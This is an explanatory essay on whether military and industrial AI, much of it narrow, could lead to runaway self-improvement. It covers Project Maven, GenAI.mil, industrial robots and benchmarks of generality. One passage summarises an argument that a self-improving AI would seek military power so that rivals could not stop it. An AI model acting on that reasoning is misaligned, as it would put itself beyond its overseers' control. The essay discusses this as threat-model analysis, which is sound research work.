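# Narrow AI, General Intelligence and Runaway Self-Improvement

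## What do "narrow", "general" and "runaway self-improvement" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can handle. Some do a single job, such as playing chess or finding faults on a production line. Others do many: a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, can draft a contract, write software and translate a poem. Researchers have also discussed, at least since an essay by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, a hypothetical process in which AI becomes so good at designing AI that each generation builds a better one, until machines leave human ability far behind. They call it runaway self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion. A common argument for thinking that military and industrial AI brings this no closer runs as follows:

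1. Military and industrial work on AI yields narrow applications, each for one job.
2. These applications remain below human level in general intelligence.
3. Runaway self-improvement needs general intelligence.
4. Therefore military and industrial work on AI carries no risk of runaway self-improvement.

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study written for the Pentagon by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, contains a blunt version of the first two premises. JASON looked at weapons that already had some autonomy. One was the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft the size of a strike fighter that can land on a carrier. Another was the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that can ask a stranger for a password and shoot if the answer is wrong. JASON wrote that such machines were "not even a small step" towards artificial general intelligence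 (AGI), the usual name for a machine with general intelligence. According to JASON, people confuse autonomous weapons with AGI because "autonomy" can mean either choosing one's own goals or following a complicated set of rules in response to sensor readings. The sentry robot only follows rules.

A premise similar to the third appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from a few months earlier. The Council wrote that a "sufficiently intelligent AI" might start an intelligence explosion if people asked it to develop better systems. It treated this as a concern about general AI, which it thought was decades away, and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy.

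### Systems, models and applications

A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, but cannot do others until someone rebuilds or retrains it. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. JASON attributed its victory to a modest amount of chess expertise and a very fast search through possible moves. This approach was not much use for the board game Go. Google's AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, combined search with neural networks, which learn from examples. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system even when its context changes only a little.

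General intelligence is the ability to do, or quickly learn, a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Learning matters because a machine with many fixed skills still couldn't solve a new kind of problem. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for grading progress towards AGI, therefore treats the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, but physical skills as optional.

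*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the yardstick for generality. It argues that people define generality by what humans can do, and then conclude that humans have it. Yet the average educated adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster, and no human can echolocate as some animals do. The objection seems right, but it weakens the third premise more than the second. We can still describe a system as "below human level" whether or not humans deserve to be called general. But the objection casts doubt on the assumption that self-improvement requires the human range of abilities.

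A general-purpose model is a trained model that people can put to many uses without retraining it. One example is Claude, the large language model from the AI company Anthropic. An application is a product for a particular use, and it may run on a narrow system or on a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. As a product, the reviewer is about as narrow as Deep Blue, but it runs on Claude, which can do many other things. The first premise is about applications, so it could be true of an army of single-purpose products that all run on the same general-purpose model.

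Morris and colleagues trace the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. He required, among other things, that such systems be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He therefore expected general intelligence to matter in industry and the military, the same areas that the argument assigns to narrow AI.

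### Breadth and level

The phrase "below human level in general intelligence" covers both how many tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Morris and colleagues call the first generality and the second performance. Plainer words for these are breadth and level. They grade level by comparison with people who already have the skill. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means the 90th percentile, and "superhuman", the top grade, means better than everyone.

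A system can perform at a very high level but have very little breadth. The best chess engines play far better than any human, so their level is as high as the scale goes, but their breadth is one board game. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, is similarly capable and narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo from its definition of superintelligence because each is superhuman in a single domain.

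A single number cannot describe a general-purpose model. Morris and colleagues grade a system by the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, not by its best results. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or slightly better) at most other tasks, including mathematics. That rating soon became outdated. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, among AI's achievements. But performance is still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as "jagged", matching experts in examinations from law to graduate-level science while failing at some basic tasks.

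Breadth comes in degrees too. Morris and colleagues use two columns, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised that split, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and replaced it with five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the original two. The numbered argument leaves out anything between narrow and general. It also leaves out the possibility that a system can be below human level in general intelligence, because it fails at enough ordinary things, and still be far above human level at particular tasks. Under the definitions, those tasks could be the ones that make up AI research.

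### Two readings of the second premise

"These applications remain below human level in general intelligence" can be a definition or a forecast.

The claim is true if read as a definition, and then it needs no evidence. A system that can only recognise tanks in photographs cannot also write a legal brief, and if it could, nobody would call it narrow. But the definition implies only that this tank recogniser will not have general intelligence for as long as it remains a tank recogniser.

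The premise can be read as a forecast that the programmes building such systems, with their researchers, budgets, data and computers, will not produce general intelligence. The conclusion depends on this reading because it is about a whole line of work. By definition, no apprentice is a master, but it takes evidence to find out whether a workshop produces masters. The argument is persuasive partly because the definition is certain, which makes the forecast seem certain too.

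In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council thought it very unlikely that machines would match the broad intelligence of humans within twenty years, or by 2036. This was a reasonable forecast at the time, because attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had, as the Council wrote, "made little headway over many decades of research". The Council explained that narrow AI was a collection of separate problems and that each seemed to need its own methods, so there was no single solution to expand.

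JASON was more careful on this point than its remark about small steps suggests. Its study discusses a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player. Software of the time could identify the people and the instrument, but it could not tell whether a passer-by was going to put money in the player's tip bag. JASON saw no clear line between what software could already do with the picture and what seemed to require general intelligence. It thought it "by no means impossible" that existing methods could discuss the tip bag plausibly if given a large enough record of human activity. If so, what was missing might be more data rather than a separate science of general intelligence.

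Others have forecast the opposite outcome. Zweibelson (2023) expected narrow applications to expand towards general AI in the coming decades, in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, written for a Marine Corps journal. Google DeepMind researchers reported "a clear trend towards generalist, flexible AI systems" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). This field-wide trend cannot settle the matter by itself, because it does not show that the narrow programmes caused it, but it does show that the matter, unlike the definition, depends on evidence.

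### Feedback, acceleration and runaway

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so it does not require a program that rewrites its own code. Not every gain is recursive. Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), required that a system get "better at getting better". In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he explained that a system that buys more memory chips of the same type becomes bigger but no better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster type of memory would count.

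Loops of this kind are ordinary. Engineers design each generation of computer chips with software that runs on the previous generation, so better chips help to make better chips. This loop has repeated many times without causing runaway growth. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, which is very fast but roughly steady.

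Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing hardware. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express the condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs grows by 1%. Let *A* be the level of a technology, and hold the number of researchers fixed. If raising *A* by 1% raises the yearly improvement in *A* by more than 1%, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If it raises the yearly improvement by less than 1%, the growth rate falls.

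If a technology becomes twice as good and the elasticity is 0.5, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of about 1.4. Because the technology being improved is already twice as good, the growth rate drops by nearly 30%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same. At 1.5, the yearly improvement rises by a factor of about 2.8, and the growth rate goes up by about 40%. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in chips has therefore taken ever more research effort, and would have slowed with a fixed staff. Chips have the feedback loop without the acceleration, and the same could be true of AI that helps to build AI.

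Runaway self-improvement requires still more, namely self-sustaining acceleration strong enough to carry AI far past human ability. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape long before then, though it is unknown where. Acceleration could also stop early because the thing that AI is improving has a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that do the basic arithmetic on AI chips. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, their efficiency can at most double. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. The looser sense, in which AI ends up far beyond humans,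 is the one that matters for the argument.

The press and the industry use these terms much more loosely. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, of which Anthropic had reported signs. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems. These statements are compatible because they concern different things. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean only that AI is helping to develop better AI, as chips already help to design better chips.

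The remaining questions are mostly factual. Premise 1 depends on whether military and industrial AI systems are themselves still narrow or only their uses are. The forecast in premise 2 depends on whether general ability can grow out of narrow training. Premise 3 needs the most testing. That means asking why runaway self-improvement would need general ability, what happened when researchers set AI systems to improve AI, how much of AI research a machine must be able to do before progress becomes self-sustaining, and whether skill at AI research alone could be enough. Because the conclusion is a claim about risk, it also matters how much of AI research AI can do now and where developers and policy proposals draw the line.

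## Are military and industrial AI systems still narrow?

Many of the AI systems used in armed forces and factories are as narrow as the first premise says. A well-documented example is the computer vision in Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's vision models label objects in video or satellite images. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, possible targets appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen, and human analysts check the labels. The training data included at least 4 million hand-labelled images of warships and other military objects, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Such a model can only sort objects into the categories its trainers chose, so it cannot work out, for example,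 why a convoy is moving.

Narrow systems can still have large effects. In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven's software matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS.

Autonomous flight can be just as specialised. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Swift converts images from an onboard camera and readings from motion sensors into commands for thrust and rotation. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the results. Swift was not trained to recover from crashes, and its vision system only worked if the track looked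 as it had in training. Human pilots can often fly on after a crash, and they cope with changes in lighting.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest for air-combat programs in August 2020. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It received exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, which no real pilot has, and operated the flight controls and throttle. It could only fight a single opponent at close range with a gun. DARPA later put similar programs into a modified F-16. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

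Many industrial AI systems are narrow too. A fault-prediction system uses sensor readings, such as temperature and pressure, to estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. Researchers often test the method on NASA's simulated jet-engine data, predicting how many flights an engine has left from 21 sensor readings per flight. A model trained on those engines can't predict when a gearbox will fail. Failure data for a new type of machine can take years to collect because well-maintained machines seldom fail.

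Visual inspection systems score how abnormal a product looks in photographs, and often map the suspicious area. A common test, *MVTec AD* (Bergmann and colleagues, 2019), covers 15 kinds of object and surface, including screws, pills and leather. The training photographs show only flawless examples, so the system learns what normal looks like. Developers have usually trained a separate model for each category. A model trained on screws cannot check pills or determine whether a scratch will matter to the customer.

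Most factory robots are even narrower. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024. A typical welding arm senses the positions of its own joints and commands its motors to follow a path an engineer has programmed. If a part arrives a few centimetres out of place, an arm without extra sensors welds in the wrong spot.

Chip layout is a more intellectual job, but the systems for it are also specialised. Google's method, described in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), takes a list of a chip's components and their connections, places the large blocks one at a time, and produces a floor plan in under six hours. Training on earlier chips makes it better at laying out new ones, so it has some breadth within its task, but it cannot decide what a chip should do. Google used it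 to lay out its own AI chips, an example of AI helping to build AI.

### General-purpose models in the Pentagon

Armed forces now use general-purpose models as well. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It said it was also giving military commands access to recent language models "for general purpose use" and embedding models in existing platforms, including Maven. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the contract papers, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. It reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed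 to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it should rarely decline a request.

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for its roughly 3 million military and civilian personnel. It began with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Most uses are office work. Staff can use the military version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms, and officials have used the site to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

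The Defense Department moved quickly away from narrow or home-made tools. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the administration took office in 2025, with "homebrew, bespoke models" from military laboratories. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports him saying that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, and that about half a million used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, attributes the higher figure in its title to a senior official. Mazol said the department would also put the leading models on its secret and top-secret networks.

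User counts do not measure how much work the models do. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to their inbox or to other software, and could not use it to build agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps). Yet Harper reports that staff had built 100,000 agents on the site by April. Access evidently varied, and some of the workforce had a general-purpose model but few ways to use it.

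### What lies beneath an application

Maven began with narrow AI models and now also uses a general-purpose one. Vision models still find the objects, but the data company Palantir has added software that connects Maven to a large language model. Users can ask about the battlefield in ordinary language, and the model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, suggest what an enemy intends and draft possible courses of action. An intelligence official cited by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If this single anonymous estimate is right, the general model contributes substantially to the work. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that plain-language requests also opened Maven to a far wider range of users.

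Maven used Claude as its language model until 2026. The Pentagon then demanded a contract that would allow any lawful use of Claude. When Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps was already planning in March to use Maven without Claude. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, including everything on Maven. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, but he was a party to the dispute and so hardly a neutral judge of Claude.

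Maven meanwhile kept its name and purpose, which shows that a customer can replace the model and keep the application. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's users increased from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, largely because of the war with Iran.

The legal dispute was still open in late November. A federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, although a court in California had ruled against a parallel designation a month earlier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

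A developer turns a general-purpose model into a narrow application mostly by writing standing instructions, supplying the relevant documents, connecting a few software tools and deciding what the user may ask. For example, a travel-form assistant needs the travel rules and access to the form. The underlying model can still write software or discuss chemistry, but those abilities are hard to reach from the travel-form screen.

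The number of AI applications is a poor measure of what the underlying models can do. When officials announced that GenAI.mil had 100,000 agents, Gemini was the only family of models on the site, so the count did not mean that the department had a separate narrow system for each task.

Recent military writing sometimes fails to distinguish narrow uses of AI from narrow models. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) describes AI today as "prolific yet tied to specific and narrow applications" and gives ChatGPT and Grok as examples. That description fits many uses of these models, but the models themselves are not narrow.

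A product built on a general-purpose model cannot always do everything the model can. For example, a model on a closed network without permission to run code cannot carry out AI research there, even if it would be good at it elsewhere. Maven's language model may be more directly connected to software development, since Palantir offers a tool for building new functions with it. CSIS thinks it possible that AI agents write some of Maven's own code, but neither the government nor its contractors had confirmed this. Even if agents do write some of the code, they would be improving Maven, which is very different from improving the model.

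Maven has also become broader as an application. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems by September 2026. It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Much of that breadth could come from combining narrow tools on one screen, so it is weaker evidence against the premise than the language model is.

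### General-purpose models in industry

Factories have begun to use language models for some of the work around their machines. Siemens' Industrial Copilot, for example, uses OpenAI's models to help engineers write the code that controls factory equipment. These models can do many kinds of tasks, although the equipment itself still does one job.

Robot foundation models bring this breadth closer to the machinery. These large models learn from many robots and tasks, so developers need not start again for each one. Google DeepMind built *RT-2* (Brohan and colleagues, 2023) by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The training data represented each movement as a string of numbers, which the model could produce in the same way as words. In tests with unfamiliar objects and settings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, against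 32% for its predecessor. It could apply what it had learned from the web to things the robot had never handled, but it gained no physical skills beyond those in the recordings.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a model from the company Physical Intelligence, was trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven kinds of robot performing 68 tasks. With further training on particular tasks, the same model could fold laundry and assemble boxes. It was still narrower than a language model, and these were laboratory demonstrations, but they show that a robot's controller need not be as specialised as its job. A factory robot that only packs boxes could run on a model that has also learned to fold shirts.

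Adoption surveys seldom separate narrow systems from general ones. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, a figure that includes both kinds. A more useful figure is the 23% who said their organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, because McKinsey defined agents as systems that run on foundation models. The survey covered offices as well as factories, so it does not show how many production lines have changed.

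Whether the first premise is true also depends on what "industrial" means. It still describes most of the equipment installed in factories, but it is false of commercial AI development as a whole, because the main AI products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are general-purpose models. The Pentagon buys from these companies, so even its narrow applications now often depend on work on general-purpose AI.

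### Incentives for and against generality

Narrow systems are easier to test and certify. Engineers can show a tank recogniser thousands of labelled photographs and count its mistakes, but no set of tests can cover every request a person might type into a language model. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data cover them. This is feasible for a program that detects runways but far harder for a general-purpose system.

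A shortage of computing power also favours models fitted to particular uses. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference Harper covered that the department did not have enough computing power to put AI into everything. He wanted models of "the right size and scope and shape" for their uses. The shortage is worse for secret work, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre.

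Weapons and machines also have to carry their computers or stay connected to them. A small drone has little power to spare, and an enemy can jam its radio link to a data centre. Large models can also be too slow. The largest version of RT-2, which ran on remote computers, could issue only one to three commands a second, far too few for a drone race. The newer π0 can issue up to 50, but a single-purpose model will usually remain smaller and cheaper.

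The main practical argument for generality is that narrow systems can fail in situations they were not trained for. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA test in which Marines tried to approach a sensor whose software had learned to detect people walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. None of the eight Marines was detected. Their methods would not have fooled even an inattentive human guard, who would know that boxes do not move by themselves. In 2019 DARPA began a research programme, SAIL-ON, on AI that could cope when the rules or surroundings changed without warning. The Pentagon was therefore funding research on a central part of general intelligence well before it bought language models.

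Competition adds a second pressure. Graham reported that the Pentagon's AI chief rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Michael concluded from the Anthropic dispute that the department should have several suppliers, since the leading model could change from month to month. A customer who wants whichever general-purpose model is currently best gives every supplier a reason to improve.

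Some writers expect military competition to go much further. Zweibelson imagines an AI that can produce a doctoral dissertation as good as a human's in a month. Its owner could run a thousand copies and use some of their discoveries to improve the AI. He argues that a country without such a system would have no defence against one that had it, so rivals must race to be first. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) argues that an AI would have reason to acquire military power if rivals could stop it, whatever its final goals. Turchin and Denkenberger expect this tendency to merge with national defence, and think that a superintelligence created in a defence setting would improve itself faster. Both arguments are about what states and machines would have reason to do, and neither provides evidence that a defence ministry is building such a system.

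In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI in the coming years at approximately zero. He accepts that machines will beat people at many specific tasks, but thinks that military decisions depend on judgement about goals and values, which stays with humans. He also warns that contractors and officials benefit from talk of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race for superintelligence. That is a good reason to distrust their forecasts, but also to expect funding for general AI research to continue, because fear of a rival can attract money whether or not the fear is justified.

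*Artificial Intelligence* (Griesmyer, 2018), a monograph for the US Army's staff college, describes earlier periods in which researchers promised human-like general intelligence, the hardware fell short, and government and military funding stopped. That history gives an army reason to prefer purpose-built tools that work now. In 2026, however, general-purpose models are working products with more than a million military users, so their funding no longer depends only on promises.

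These incentives mostly affect different parts of the process. Testing, cost and hardware favour narrowness in the system deployed in a drone or factory, while competition favours generality in the model developers start from. The two can even support each other. A company can use a large general-purpose model to produce training examples for a small specialised one, so a buyer who insists on the small model may still be paying for the large one.

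The Pentagon is a minor source of that money. Its four contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, while Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that $3 trillion will be invested in US data centres by 2029. Even if every armed force went back to single-purpose tools, the companies would still have most of their reasons to build general-purpose models.

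## Can general ability grow out of narrow training?

Large language models are a reason to doubt the forecast in the second premise, that work on narrow tasks will not produce general intelligence. Their training begins with one task, predicting the next word of a text, yet the Pentagon uses them for work ranging from targeting to travel forms. The more general the models are, the more strongly they count against the forecast, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure their generality.

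### Measures of generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a market. The agent's score is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

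score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simple environments therefore carry the most weight, and adding ten bits to the length of the shortest program cuts an environment's weight to about a thousandth. A perfect chess player that can do nothing else scores close to zero, because chess contributes only one small term to an infinite sum.

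Nobody can calculate this score, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can give any agent that runs on a computer a score close to the maximum.

François Chollet objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data, so what matters is how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Without its weights, his formula averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

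intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has encountered before. Suppose two people with the same background learn an unfamiliar card game, one in three rounds and the other in three hundred. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, even though both now play equally well.

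Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require hardly any knowledge. Every puzzle in the harder second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition built around the test. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and how to win.

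*A Definition of AGI* bases its measure of general intelligence on psychology. It lists ten broad human abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

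An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs overall performance, so it combines the ten scores in a range of ways, from the ordinary average to stricter ones in which a single zero makes the total zero. This lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-part score measures how many human abilities a system covers, but not whether it can cope with new conditions, which was Chollet's main concern.

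### Why scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, general intelligence, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same analysis to language models, treating each model as a person who had taken several tests. For 19 models and five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40–60% in humans. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, covering 591 models, found 66%. The number of factors is in dispute, since one study mentioned in the *ADELE technical blog* found three.

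Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how closely benchmarks agree when they rank models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank them identically. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. How models rank in mathematics therefore predicts how they rank in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

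The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this regularity to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the recorded scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a version of ARC-AGI with a difficulty of about 145, for example, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%.

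Scores on different tests can rise together without a common ability causing the rise. Children's height and vocabulary both grow with age. Similarly, newer models are better at most things because developers trained them with more computing power and data. Epoch warns that this is part of the reason benchmark scores correlate when the models compared span many years.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's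 Claude models were unusually good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched the company's emphasis on coding.

Krakauer's results point the same way. The main factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The later group had just four models, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

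The current leading models are strong in almost every field, with moderate differences between fields. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. Epoch also calculates the index for single fields, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 166 overall. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 also led the company's trial tests of planning for robots and building interactive 3D scenes. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Fable 5.2 97.7%.

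### A narrow objective on broad data

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) was the first striking case of a model gaining many skills from training on one task. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in about 8 million web pages, then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. At answering questions about a passage, it matched three of four earlier systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. It also produced rough summaries of articles when OpenAI added "TL;DR", internet shorthand for a summary, to the end of the text.

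GPT-3, from 2020, had the same objective and over a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request. Given some worked sums, it got nearly all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones. To see whether it had memorised the answers, OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. The skill grew with scale, as a version with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion got only about half of the two-digit problems right.

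Next-word prediction is a narrow objective, but doing it well draws on a wide range of abilities. A model will better predict the next words of a sum, a French translation or the last page of a detective story if it can add, translate or work out who did it. In 2017, JASON guessed that software might need only more data to discuss the accordion player's tip bag, and that guess looked good by the time of GPT-3.

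Many other systems became extremely skilled and stayed narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separate network for each, and training on Go did not improve its chess. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools like AlphaFold, but that they use the language models for jobs such as reading the literature, writing and coding. AlphaFold could not have learned to do those jobs by training on more protein structures.

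The network's design does not explain the difference. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Google DeepMind researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million chess games annotated by a chess engine. The transformer reached grandmaster strength in fast online games but could only play chess.

The training objective doesn't explain general ability either. Alexander Rives and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to fill in hidden amino acids in 250 million protein sequences, much as a language model fills in words. The network learned several things without labels, including features of protein structure and the effects of mutations. It became broad within biology because the sequences reflected many biological facts, but it couldn't learn about law or cooking from them.

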